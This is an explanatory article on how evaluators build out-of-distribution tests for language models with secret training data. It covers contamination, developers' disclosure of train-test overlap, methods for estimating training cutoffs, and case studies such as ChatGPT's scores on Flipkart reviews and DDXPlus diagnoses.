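# Out-of-distribution test data for language models with undisclosed training data

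## What out-of-distribution means when the training data is secret

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test measures how well a machine-learning model does on data unlike the data it learned from. Researchers run such tests because a high score on familiar material can come from memory, or from shortcuts that stop working when the material changes. The idea predates large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and comes from a time when testers usually had access to the training data.

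For most leading language models, only the developer has the training data, so outside evaluators build tests without it. Some collect real text from after the model's stated cutoff, the date when the developer says its training data ends. Others rewrite existing test questions or create new ones by hand or with a program. Whether the resulting test is OOD depends on how it relates to the training data, and outsiders know very little about that relationship for commercial models.

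### The classical set-up

In the textbook case, the evaluator has both the training examples and the test examples. Each example pairs an input x, such as a product review, with its correct answer y, such as "positive" or "negative". The training examples come from a probability distribution P, which describes how often each possible example occurs, and the test examples come from a distribution Q. The test is in-distribution if P and Q are identical and out-of-distribution if they differ.

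For decades, researchers in natural language processing mostly tested models in-distribution, by shuffling one dataset, training on part of it and testing on the rest. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of 449 papers, describes how this practice lost credibility. Scores on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to over 90 in less than a year. Yet models with excellent in-distribution scores kept failing when the genre changed, or when someone wrote test sentences for which the models' shortcuts gave wrong answers.

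P and Q can differ in two basic ways, because the probability of an example is a product:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

The first factor is how often the input occurs, and the second is how likely each answer is to be correct for that input. In a covariate shift, only the first factor changes. Suppose a program learns to classify software reviews by sentiment and is then used on mascara reviews. The new reviews often mention lashes and clumps, which software reviews rarely do, but "I want my money back" is still negative.

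In a concept shift the second factor changes, so the same input has a different right answer. Hupkes and colleagues, who call this "label shift", give the example "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. As the example suggests, concept shift and covariate shift often occur together. Concept shift is a poor test of generalisation because it is unclear what a model should do with an input whose right answer has changed without notice. The usual fix is to add the missing context to the input ("mascara review: it doesn't run"), which turns the concept shift into a covariate shift.

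The right answer to a factual question can change over time. "Who is the prime minister?" may have a different answer after an election than before it. Adding a date to the question removes the ambiguity, but a model whose training data ends before the election still lacks the fact, so its wrong answer doesn't measure how well it generalises.

### What a secret training set takes away

For a proprietary model, the evaluator has the test distribution Q but has to guess the training distribution P. Hupkes and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the "wug" test, in which psychologists since the 1950s have asked people to inflect invented words. Researchers could give the same test to a large language model, but without the training data they cannot establish that the invented words were new to it, and "wug" itself has been in print since 1958.

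P is also more than one body of text. A language model is first pretrained to predict text, mostly from the web. Post-training then includes instruction tuning on examples of requests and good responses, reinforcement learning that rewards some outputs over others, and safety training. These later stages use their own data, which may be newer than the pretraining text. A set of exam questions could be missing from the web crawl but present in the instruction data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, add that public reports often fail to capture these separate stages, and that developers' internal records may not capture them well either. Even a complete inventory would not yield a single P in the textbook sense, because the model is trained in successive stages with different objectives.

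The breadth of web text is another difficulty. Taken literally, the definition makes almost every test of a language model OOD, because no test has the same mix of contents as a crawl of the web. But hardly any test lies wholly outside that mix either, because the web includes even recipes in Latin and tax advice in verse. Knowing that P and Q differ is therefore of little use to an evaluator, who also needs to know how they differ and by how much.

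### Unseen, rare and absent

Descriptions of a test set as OOD tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

A tester who calls an item out-of-distribution may be making one of three claims. The weakest is that the item itself was not in the training data, which makes it out-of-example. Very possibly nobody has written down the question "What is 48,217 times 9,356?", but the web has many other long multiplication problems. A stronger claim is that items of this kind are rare in the training data, as long multiplication in Roman numerals presumably is. The strongest is that the training data contains no items of this kind, and good candidates for that are hard to name. A newly invented arithmetic operation might qualify, provided it is not an existing operation with a new symbol.

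A kind of text can be rare in a corpus and still give the model many examples to learn from. If it accounts for one document in a million, and the corpus holds three billion documents (both figures are illustrative), the model has had 3,000 examples.

A text's date can support the claim that it was not in the training data, but not the claim that it differs in kind from the training data. A football report from last night cannot have been in a corpus that closed last year, but it resembles thousands of reports that were. Researchers who tested ChatGPT acknowledged this limit by calling their own recent data only "out-of-example".

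Even that first claim can fail if the training data contains test items or close variants of them, which is called contamination. Zhang and colleagues describe three ways this can happen: web crawlers pick up published test sets, test designers build questions from text that was already public, and developers may store the questions that evaluators send to a model and train later models on them.

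Close variants of test data make contamination hard to find. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables, reports a search of a training corpus for a dataset on women's participation in the labour force. The corpus contained all 753 test rows with their correct answers, under slightly different column names ("k618" in one source, "kids618" in the other). The researchers could find them because they had the corpus. Even with the corpus, the standard technique, which looks for runs of words that occur in both training and test data, misses translations, summaries and paraphrases, as Zhang and colleagues point out. It also raises false alarms over stock phrases and quotations from news and books.

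Researchers may have to choose the training data themselves to be confident of the strongest claim, that a kind of input is absent from it. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) concede that true OOD data is hard to define for models with vast pretraining data. They therefore trained a small model of 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories generated by GPT-4, and then gave it stories with typos. They expected the corpus to contain no typos, which anyone with a copy can check. Nobody could expect the same of web text, where misspellings are common. When every word contained a typo, the model's sixth layer activated nearly 30% more distinct features (internal patterns that a second network identifies) than it did on clean text.

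### Assumed shifts

The usual situation is what Hupkes and colleagues call an assumed shift, a difference between training and test data that researchers suppose exists but have neither measured nor grounded in earlier work. One of their examples is BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark. It includes several tasks meant to measure generalisation, but the training data of the models it tested was not public. A shift can also be assumed when researchers have the training data. Hupkes and colleagues cite the papers that introduced GPT-3 and PaLM, large models from OpenAI and Google. In both cases, the researchers had the training data but published no extensive analysis of how it related to their tests.

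An assumed shift may well be real. General knowledge of language sometimes makes it very plausible, and a text about an event after the cutoff differs from the training data in at least that respect. But the evaluator cannot measure the size of the shift, and so cannot say that one test lies further from the training data than another.

The same taxonomy sorts shifts by their source, because the source determines how much the experimenter controls. Natural shifts occur between collections of text, such as two periods or two genres, and include text from after a model's cutoff. Other shifts come from splitting a natural corpus in an unnatural way, such as putting all the long sentences into the test set. In a generated shift, either the training or the test data is natural and the other is purpose-built, as when test questions are rewritten or invented. In a fully generated experiment, both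 are artificial. The typo experiment on TinyStories was fully generated, so its designers could describe both the training and the test data in detail.

When the training data is secret, an experimenter can control only the test data. They can compare two versions of a question cleanly by changing one property and keeping everything else the same, but they don't know how often either version appeared in training.

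### How much developers disclose

If developers published their training data, or at least its overlap with the tests they report, evaluators could check many of these assumptions. Zhang and colleagues examined the flagship models of 30 developers, using results from before September 2024, and found adequate information about overlap for nine. Four of these had open training data. The other five, including GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1, had a published overlap analysis or a description of how the developer had filtered out test questions beforehand. The 21 models without adequate information included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

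Newer counts of disclosure look worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and none adequately disclosed train-test overlap, not even IBM, which scored 95 overall. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, but the index had changed both its indicators and its set of companies, which may explain part of the fall. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied the index's pretraining indicators to 41 releases whose weights anyone can download, and again none met the overlap requirement.

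The counts of nine and zero rest on different standards, so they don't show a decline. The index gives credit only if a developer reports overlap for every capability evaluation it publishes, along with the method. Zhang and colleagues accepted much less. Llama 3.1 passes their test because Meta reported overlap for key benchmarks, but fails Islam and Zaman's because Meta did not report it for every benchmark. Fourteen of the 41 releases scored zero even though they came with enough information for outsiders to obtain the training data, because no one had reported the overlap. Researchers can measure the overlap themselves for those models, but for GPT-4 they have only OpenAI's own analysis.

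Overlap statistics help determine whether a test item was in the training data, but judging whether that kind of item was rare requires knowing the composition of the corpus. Islam and Zaman found that reporting on composition had actually become less detailed. Meta's report on the first Llama model named seven sources with their shares, such as 67% from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 2% from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For Llama 3.1, the company gave four broad categories: general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, code, and multilingual text. Those categories don't reveal how many exam questions or film reviews the training data contained. Of the 41 releases, three met the requirement for a breakdown by domain.

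New laws have changed this only a little so far. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, looked for these summaries and reviewed five, largely from open-source projects. As of March 2026, they had found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary", but Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* notes that the statute does not define how much detail that means. The summary must state when the developer collected the data, which could help date a corpus, but an evaluator could not use a summary at that level to determine whether the corpus contained a particular question.

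Evaluators can at least report when the overlap between training and test data is unknown. *MVEB* (2026), a benchmark for models that turn video into numerical representations, lists the disclosed overlap for each of its 33 models. For the seven whose developers do not name their training datasets, it lists "not available" rather than zero, which would suggest there was no overlap.

### Five causes of a score gap

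Without access to the training corpus, the most common evidence of contamination is that a model scores well on an old test and worse on a new one. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on problems from the programming site Codeforces and said there was no contamination. Zhang and colleagues recount that outsiders then found the model solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems they tried and none of the more recent ones. Zhang and colleagues think overlap with the training data contributed significantly. That is the natural explanation for such an extreme gap, but the gap alone doesn't establish it, because the newer problems might also have been harder.

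A gap between a model's scores on an old and a new test set can have five causes. The model may have memorised old items, which doesn't help it on the new ones. The distribution may have changed, so that the topics or wording are less familiar at the same level of difficulty. The new items may be harder, for people too. Some may depend on facts from after the training data ends, which the model could not know. The answer key may also contain errors, so that right answers are marked wrong. An out-of-distribution test is meant to measure the effect of the second cause, the change in distribution.

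In a hypothetical case, a model scores 80% on an old test and 58% on a new one. An all-knowing evaluator could change the old test into the new one step by step and watch the score fall.

| Version of the test (all numbers invented) | Accuracy | Points lost | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test as published | 80% | | |
| Memorised questions swapped for unseen equivalents | 73% | 7 | Lost memorisation |
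| Topics and wording of the new test, same difficulty | 69% | 4 | Changed distribution |
| Difficulty of the new test | 64% | 5 | Harder items |
| Questions on later events included | 60% | 4 | Unknowable facts |
| New answer key, errors included | 58% | 2 | Faulty labels |

A real evaluator sees only the first and last scores. Someone who attributed the whole 22-point gap to contamination would overstate its effect threefold, and someone who attributed it all to a failure to generalise would be even further off. The parts can also cancel, so a small gap does not rule out contamination. If the new items had been 5 points easier instead of 5 points harder, the gap would have been 12 points with the same amount of memorisation.

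The split is not unique, because the causes interact. If the old answer key contained a mistake that the model had memorised, the point it earned there is due to both memorisation and faulty labels, and the order of the steps determines which cause it is counted under. Chance adds more uncertainty. With 100 questions in each test, a gap of 22 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 34, and that 24-point width is larger than any single entry in the table.

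A well-designed test can rule out some causes of a drop in accuracy. Suresh and colleagues also put typos into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, a model trained on undisclosed web text. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The questions were otherwise unchanged, so the drop cannot be due to facts the model had no way of knowing, and faulty labels can explain it only where a typo changed the right answer. Three possible causes remain. The misspelt wording may be less familiar to the model. A typo in a crucial word also makes a question harder, even for a human reader. Finally, the model may have memorised some questions, and a misspelling could stop it from recalling the answers. This is plausible because Zhang and colleagues found wording from an MMLU question in The Pile, a public training corpus.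 Testing people on the same misspelt questions would help to show how much of the drop comes from added difficulty, but separating the other two causes would require access to Llama's training data.

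## Finding out when a model's training data ends

All the text in a test made of recent text must be newer than anything the model learned from, so evaluators need to know when the training data ends. They usually use the cutoff stated in the developer's documentation, but that is a single date for a training set with many sources, and it may not be clear whether it covers the instruction data as well as the pretraining text. Several research groups have therefore estimated cutoffs from how models behave. These estimates can be years earlier than the newest text in the training data, because they tend to reflect when most of the data was written.

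### Perplexity on dated versions of a page

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) uses the old versions of articles that Wikipedia keeps to estimate when a language model's training data ends. The idea is that a model should be best at predicting the version of an article that its training data contained. The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023.

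Their measure is perplexity. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a probability given the ones before it. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower values mean more predictable text.

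Cheng and colleagues computed the perplexity of the first 512 tokens of every version of each Wikipedia article. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values to remove outliers, such as pages that briefly became redirects, and averaged the rest. They then rescaled the monthly averages to run from 0 to 1. The month with the lowest value is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Since the same articles recur every month, differences in topic largely cancel out. The method requires the model's token probabilities but not its training data.

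Comparing perplexity across monthly versions of Wikipedia articles gave the right answer for models trained on The Pile, a public corpus. The Pile contains a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and the perplexity of models such as GPT-J and Pythia drops at exactly that month. Cheng and colleagues also tried *New York Times* articles, which have a publication date but no monthly versions. Perplexity rose for articles from early 2020, when The Pile's last web crawl ends.

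### Old pages in new crawls

The method gave stranger results for newer models. RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's first Llama model, was trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its perplexity is lowest on Wikipedia versions from mid-2019.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training corpora for copies of the articles. They retrieved the ten most similar documents for each article, kept those whose edit distance from some monthly version was under 20% of the document's length, and assigned each to the month with the closest version. In RedPajama, over 80% of the copies matched versions from before 2023.

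Part of the explanation is that much of the training text comes from Common Crawl. A crawl from 2023 contains whatever was online that year, including Wikipedia text dating back to 2016, much of it on other websites. Falcon's developers built a web corpus from crawls up to February 2023 and excluded Wikipedia's own site. A model trained only on that corpus still has its lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from around January 2020.

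The other cause is imperfect removal of duplicates. The developers of C4, another web corpus, deleted repeated three-sentence passages, but Cheng and colleagues found a pair of documents that survived because their white space differed. Other near-copies differ only in their citation numbers. An old article can therefore occur many times in a corpus, while the newest version typically occurs once. The Pile largely avoided this because it has little web text and its developers deliberately included the Wikipedia copy three times. When the researchers tested a Pythia model trained on a deduplicated Pile, the sharp dip disappeared and the estimated date moved earlier.

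A model can have an effective cutoff of 2019 even if its training data includes text from 2023, because perplexity is lowest for the versions of a document that are most common in the corpus. A few newer copies may barely affect perplexity.

### The year implied by verb tense

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, use grammar instead. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model will probably continue with "was". Given "In 2040 there", it will probably continue with "will". The researchers ran through the years from 1950 to 2050 and compared the combined probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The first year in which the second group is more probable is the estimate. Adding a month to the prompt gives a finer one.

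They tried this on 13 base models, meaning models before post-training, and compared the results with the dates on which the training data ended. The estimates were off by 0.85 years on average, or 0.75 years with the month included. Perplexity estimates were off by 2.71 years. Five of the models show the range (differences in months are in brackets):

| Model | Training data ends | Perplexity | Verb tense, by year | Verb tense, by month |
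|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | March 2020 (6 early) | 2020 (exact) | May 2020 (4 early) |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | June 2019 (48 early) | 2021 (24 early) | January 2023 (5 early) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 (55 early) | 2022 (12 early) | April 2023 (8 early) |
| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | October 2018 (62 early) | 2023 (exact) | January 2024 (1 late) |
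| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | September 2018 (63 early) | 2024 (12 late) | January 2029 (61 late) |

The comparison somewhat understates the accuracy of the perplexity method, which estimates a cutoff for Wikipedia rather than for the whole corpus. GPT-NeoX was trained on The Pile, and the estimate counted as six months early is the exact date of The Pile's Wikipedia copy. The "true" dates are also less certain than they look, even though all of this data is public. RedPajama's perplexity estimate is 48 months early if the data ends in June 2023, but Cheng and colleagues date its last web crawl to January 2023 and its Wikipedia copy to March 2023, which would make the gap 43 or 45 months. For the first OLMo model, Cheng and colleagues give a later date than the other paper does.

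The tense method is far off for one model, OLMo2-7B, with a month-level estimate of January 2029. Without that model, the average month-level error would be under five months. But verb tense, like perplexity, depends on the make-up of the training data. OLMo2's developers pretrained it in two stages, first on a large web corpus and then on a smaller curated one. The 7B model's estimate was 2022 after the first stage and 2024 after the second. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often phrases such as "In 2021 there was" occur in samples of the two corpora, and the year implied by the counts was 2020 for the first corpus and 2024 for the second.

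Asking a model what year it is works less well, because the answer mainly reflects the years in its instruction data. Base versions of OLMo2 gave inconsistent answers and settled on 2023 only after instruction tuning. A model fine-tuned on instruction data with every year moved forward by 200 answered 2223.

### Questions about the news

Both of these methods need token probabilities, which the makers of commercial models often withhold. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) built *LLMLagBench*, which needs only the model's answers to questions about the news. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions, and kept the 1,713 that people could not have answered before the event. For example, they kept a question about who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024, but rejected one about the date of Cinco de Mayo.

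A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matches the reference answer. Its scores agreed well with two human annotators' scores on a sample of 500 questions. An algorithm then looks for changepoints, which are dates when the average score shifts abruptly. It divides the series of scores into segments with roughly constant averages and penalizes each extra segment so that it ignores small fluctuations.

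The researchers keep a public leaderboard that also lists the developers' stated cutoffs. A selection from the paper and the leaderboard:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Detected changepoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125) | Sep 2021 | Sep 2021, Apr 2022 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Jul 2024 | Sep 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Jan 2025 | Dec 2024 |
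| Claude Opus 4.5 | Aug 2025 | Aug 2022, Jan 2025 |

The evidence for GPT-4o is unusually consistent. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) gave the same version of the model undated front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal* and asked when they had appeared. The model named the right month and year for 90% of the days before October 2023 and 21% of the days after.

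Many other models have what Pęzik and colleagues call partial cutoffs. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on questions about events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The researchers suggest that such a model may have had its main pretraining on data up to early 2023, followed by more limited updates. Refusals make cutoffs harder to identify, because post-training can teach a model to decline questions about recent events even if its training data covered them. Sonnet 4 declined 29% of the questions in the first period, 47% in the second and 95% in the third.

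Some of the early changepoints may not mark training stages. At least eleven models from nine developers have their first changepoint in the same two weeks of February 2023, and it is unlikely that all nine companies ended a training stage then. They may have relied on a common source of data whose coverage stopped, but the questions themselves may also have become harder. On the leaderboard of Pęzik and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash falls from 1.61 in February 2023 to 1.11 in March and is back at 1.54 by May, though its only changepoint is in June 2024. Several models also dip in August 2021, long before their cutoffs.

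### The last training text

A test designer needs the date of the newest text used in any stage of training. These methods instead show when a model's knowledge becomes sparse, which can be long before that date.

Claude Opus 4.5's second changepoint, for example, is in January 2025, seven months before its stated cutoff. Its average leaderboard score drops from 1.50 for events in December 2024 to 0.62 for February 2025, but it still scores 0.46 on events from April, when models with earlier cutoffs score close to zero. Someone who relied on this changepoint to build a test from spring 2025 news would probably include events that the training data covered.

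The stated cutoff can also be too early. GPT-3.5 Turbo's second changepoint came seven months after its stated cutoff, which suggests that it had some knowledge of events in between. That knowledge might come from post-training, but the scores can't identify its source. Lopez-Lira and colleagues write that there is no evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback extends what a model knows. Even if they are right, the instruction data can contain recent facts.

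Poor answers about a period do not prove that the training data stops before it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model must have learned any fact it recalls, but may recall a fact only when the question is worded differently. In their tests, GPT-4o's average error on Nvidia's past share prices fell from 24% to 9% when they included the two previous months' prices in the question.

The release date is the safest cutoff to assume if the model cannot change afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues note that it is a firm upper limit on the cutoff for models with downloadable weights, because text written after the download cannot have influenced them. It is less reliable for a model that runs on the developer's servers, since the developer could update it. Some companies offer fixed versions, such as the GPT-4o version above, but users have to trust the company not to change them.

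Evaluators who wait for the release will have little suitable material at first. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that a small sample from after the cutoff often cannot distinguish real skill from memorisation. High accuracy on 400 old items and similar accuracy on 15 new ones is therefore very weak evidence of real skill.

### Web search at test time

Knowing a model's cutoff doesn't help if the model can look up the answers. Suppose its training data ends in January and an evaluator asks it in October who won an election in June. The model would have to guess without internet access, but with a search tool it can read the result, so the test measures how well it searches. If the test questions are online, it may also find the answer key.

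A model with a search tool may also use it for only some of the test items. Pęzik and colleagues warn that such a model may not detect that a question depends on recent information. Its score would then combine answers from memory with answers from the web, and an evaluator could not separate them without a record of its searches.

Limiting the search to pages from before a certain date is a partial remedy, because publishers revise articles without changing the date, and an old page may display current headlines in a sidebar. To test what a model can do without the later information, it is better to switch off search and all other network access. If the task requires documents, the evaluator can supply a fixed collection saved before the event.

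### Instructing a model to ignore later events

New test data is scarce, so some researchers use old data and tell the model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier, but this instruction cannot replace a real cutoff.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for quarterly US economic growth figures from 1990 to 2023 and told it to use no information from after 2010. They then checked whether the model correctly placed each quarter's growth above or below 2.5%. With the restriction in the system prompt, the general instructions that precede a conversation, the model was right for 97.6% of the quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of the later ones. It was right for 40% of the quarters after its real cutoff, but there were only a handful of those.

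Repeating the restriction in the question itself had more effect. The model then declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right on 69.2% of the remaining 13. In a similar test with a share index, the researchers told the model not to use any information from after the previous day. It still predicted the direction of the day's movement correctly for 69.6% of days before its real cutoff, compared with 42.2% of days after it.

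The 69.2% might look like an honest forecast, but Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that nobody can tell. Let θ be the model's parameters after training on all its data, and θₜ the parameters it would have had if training had stopped at date t. For a question Q, the researcher wants the answer that a model with θₜ would give:

Y* = argmax over y of S(y; Q, θₜ)

Here S is the score the model assigns to a possible answer y. What the researcher gets is the answer to Q plus an instruction P:

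Y = argmax over y of S(y; Q, P, θ)

The instruction changes the input but not the model's parameters θ. The model may answer correctly from skill or from memory, and it may answer wrongly because it made a mistake or because it is imitating someone who doesn't know the outcome. Researchers therefore can't infer anything about Y* from Y without further assumptions. The same argument applies to a model fine-tuned to "forget" later events, unless researchers can verify from its internals that the information is gone.

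Removing names and dates from the input is not reliable either. When the researchers gave GPT-4o anonymised transcripts of companies' calls with investors, it identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time. The researchers recommend testing on data from after the model's real cutoff, or using models trained only on text from before a given date.

Better instructions help somewhat. Gao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, built three sets of questions to test prompted cutoffs. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, used them to test instructions that make the model restate its cutoff, recall relevant facts from before that date, or do both before answering. The hardest questions depend on a later event without mentioning it. An invented example is a question about air travel in 2020 under a 2019 cutoff. GPT-4o answered these hardest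 questions appropriately for the cutoff 50.5% of the time with a plain instruction and 66.4% with the best new one. The best results for two other models were 58.6% and 71.2%. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step reduced its success to 25.1%, possibly because the reasoning brought up the events it was supposed to ignore. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, also report that models often rely on later knowledge despite an explicit cutoff.

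Asai and colleagues got a higher figure, 89.5%, by asking Llama 3.3 whether named historical events had ever occurred, with the cutoff set between zero and nine years before each event. But the correct answer under all these cutoffs is "no", so a model that became more likely to answer "no" to any question would also score well.

Experiments on verb tense suggest that an instruction can change the year a model states without making its verb tenses match. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a small OLMo2 model to take the current year from its system prompt, then tested it with 351 different years. The model stated the given year in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses implied that year in only 1.7%.

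## Reviews, diagnoses and news from after the cutoff

Telling a model to ignore later knowledge does not remove that knowledge, so evaluators who want unseen text have to find text newer than the training data. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to do this with a commercial chatbot by a team led by Microsoft Research, tested the version of 13 February 2023, less than three months after the chatbot's launch. The researchers understood its training data to end in 2021 and feared that the data included any language dataset published before 2022. They therefore chose two datasets that, by their account, came out in 2022. One contains product reviews from the Indian shopping site Flipkart, and the other, DDXPlus, contains medical cases.

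### 331 reviews and 100 patients

The Flipkart dataset has 205,053 reviews of 104 types of product, and each review is labeled positive, negative or neutral. To make the experiments easier, Wang and colleagues kept only the 331 reviews with a length between 150 and 160 (presumably characters). They describe three labels in one place but list two classes in another, so it is unclear whether they kept the neutral reviews.

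DDXPlus contains about 1.3 million synthetic patients, each with symptoms, a medical history and a true disease. The researchers drew 100 patients at random from its test set and translated their records from French with dictionaries that came with the dataset. They presented each case as the patient's age, gender and first complaint, followed by a series of doctor's questions with the patient's answers. The model had to choose the most probable of 50 diseases.

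Both tests were zero-shot, meaning that the models got no solved examples and no training on the task. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines two quantities. For a given label, precision P is the share of the model's uses of that label that are right, and recall R is the share of the items with that label that the model finds. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

which is high only if both are high. A selection of the scores, with the model sizes that the researchers list:

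| Model | Parameters | Flipkart F1 | DDXPlus F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| DeBERTa-L | 435 million | 60.6 | 4.5 |
| Flan-T5-L | 11 billion | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 28.0 | 2.4 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 28.0 | 0.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 175 billion | 57.3 | 19.6 |
| ChatGPT | 175 billion | 60.6 | 20.2 |

On the reviews, ChatGPT tied with DeBERTa-L, a 2020 model with about one four-hundredth of the parameters, but the two worked under different conditions. The version of DeBERTa-L used was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it could only choose among the labels. ChatGPT wrote free text, and the researchers had to process some models' outputs by hand. Trouble with the answer format may also explain the weakest scores. GPT-J and BLOOM have the same score on Flipkart and on all six of the study's adversarial classification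 tasks, as would happen if both gave one label to every item.

ChatGPT had the highest score on DDXPlus, but 100 patients, about two per disease, are too few to separate it from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the same family. Even for plain accuracy, a score of 20% on 100 patients has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. Wang and colleagues observed that ChatGPT tended to offer suggestions and recommend a consultation instead of committing to a diagnosis, and this tendency may explain some of its low score.

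### When someone wrote the test items

A dataset's release date is only the latest possible date for its contents. Wang and colleagues give the Flipkart dataset's release year but not the dates of its reviews. Flipkart had been selling goods for well over a decade by then, and its reviews were on public pages. A web crawl from 2020 could have picked up a review that the dataset's compilers collected two years later. It could also have picked up something close to the review's sentiment label, because shopping sites usually print a star rating next to the text.

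The claim that these reviews "did not show up" in ChatGPT's training data is therefore an assumption. Only the compilation was certainly new. A tester with the posting dates could have dropped every review posted before the cutoff, and might still have had plenty left from the 205,053.

DDXPlus is better described as a synthetic shift than as post-cutoff data. Its patients are synthetic, so none of them fell ill after 2021, and medical texts had described the diseases and their symptoms long before. The items were very probably new to ChatGPT, since the researchers assembled the English prompts for the experiment. But any difference between these prompts and the training data comes from their unusual form, a questionnaire translated phrase by phrase, and has little to do with the year of release.

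Wang and colleagues called the review and diagnosis sets "out-of-example" and defended their use by arguing that a distribution can shift over time as well as between subjects. That argument is weak for reviews, because people probably complained about phone cases in 2022 much as they had in 2020, and it hardly applies to invented patients. Later in the paper they conceded that product reviews and medical diagnoses are common on the internet, so ChatGPT's training data may cover similar distributions. They asked for new datasets from rarer domains.

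The two sets have been public for years, so a current model may have been trained on the reviews together with their labels. This means even the release date doesn't show that the data is new to the model.

### A score with nothing to compare it to

Even if all 331 reviews came from after the cutoff, ChatGPT's F1 of 60.6 would not show whether it did worse on them than on older reviews, because nobody knows what it would have scored on those. It might have scored 60 there too, if short reviews with mixed feelings are hard to label, or it might have scored 75, in which case the drop would need explaining.

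Comparing ChatGPT with another model in the table, such as DeBERTa-L, shows which one labels these reviews better, but it doesn't show how much performance either lost because of the change in data. Wang and colleagues write that the good results of OpenAI's models agree with earlier findings that in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance rise together. But they had no in-distribution scores for these tasks, and they leave a comparison with data from before 2021 to future work.

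A comparison across the cutoff would need reviews from both sides with the same mix of products, lengths and labels. It would also need more than 331 reviews per side. At that size, with accuracy around 60%, the difference between the two scores has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, which could hide a modest drop. Dates don't help with DDXPlus, but a tester could rewrite the same patients as ordinary case notes and compare scores on the two versions. This would show the effect of the questionnaire format while keeping the medical difficulty the same.

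### News questions and the choice not to answer

News avoids the problem of old text in a new dataset, because a report of an unforeseen event cannot be older than the event. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used news questions in *DecodingTrust*, a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that also included rewritten film reviews. The questions came from RealtimeQA, a collection of dated multiple-choice questions about news from outlets such as CNN and *USA Today*. They treated all 855 questions from 2020 as in-distribution, assuming that several sources in the training data would have covered each event. They used all 263 questions from 6 January to 10 March 2023 as out-of-distribution data. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 generally lacked knowledge of events after September 2021.

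This design has the older comparison set that the Flipkart test lacked. It also allows for refusals, which call for three measures:

accuracy = right answers / all questions

refusal rate = refusals / all questions

accuracy on answered questions = right answers / (all questions − refusals)

The first equals the third multiplied by (1 − refusal rate), so accuracy can fall because a model gives more wrong answers or because it declines more often. The researchers ran everything twice, the second time with "I don't know" as an extra choice, and counted that choice as a refusal. All figures are percentages:

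| Model and setting | 2020: accuracy | 2020: refused | 2020: accuracy on answered | 2023: accuracy | 2023: refused | 2023: accuracy on answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, standard | 73.45 | 15.91 | 87.34 | 44.49 | 35.74 | 69.23 |
| GPT-4, standard | 77.43 | 14.74 | 90.81 | 20.15 | 72.62 | 73.61 |
| GPT-3.5, "I don't know" offered | 69.94 | 13.68 | 81.03 | 32.32 | 50.57 | 65.38 |
| GPT-4, "I don't know" offered | 60.82 | 36.73 | 96.12 | 9.51 | 88.97 | 86.21 |

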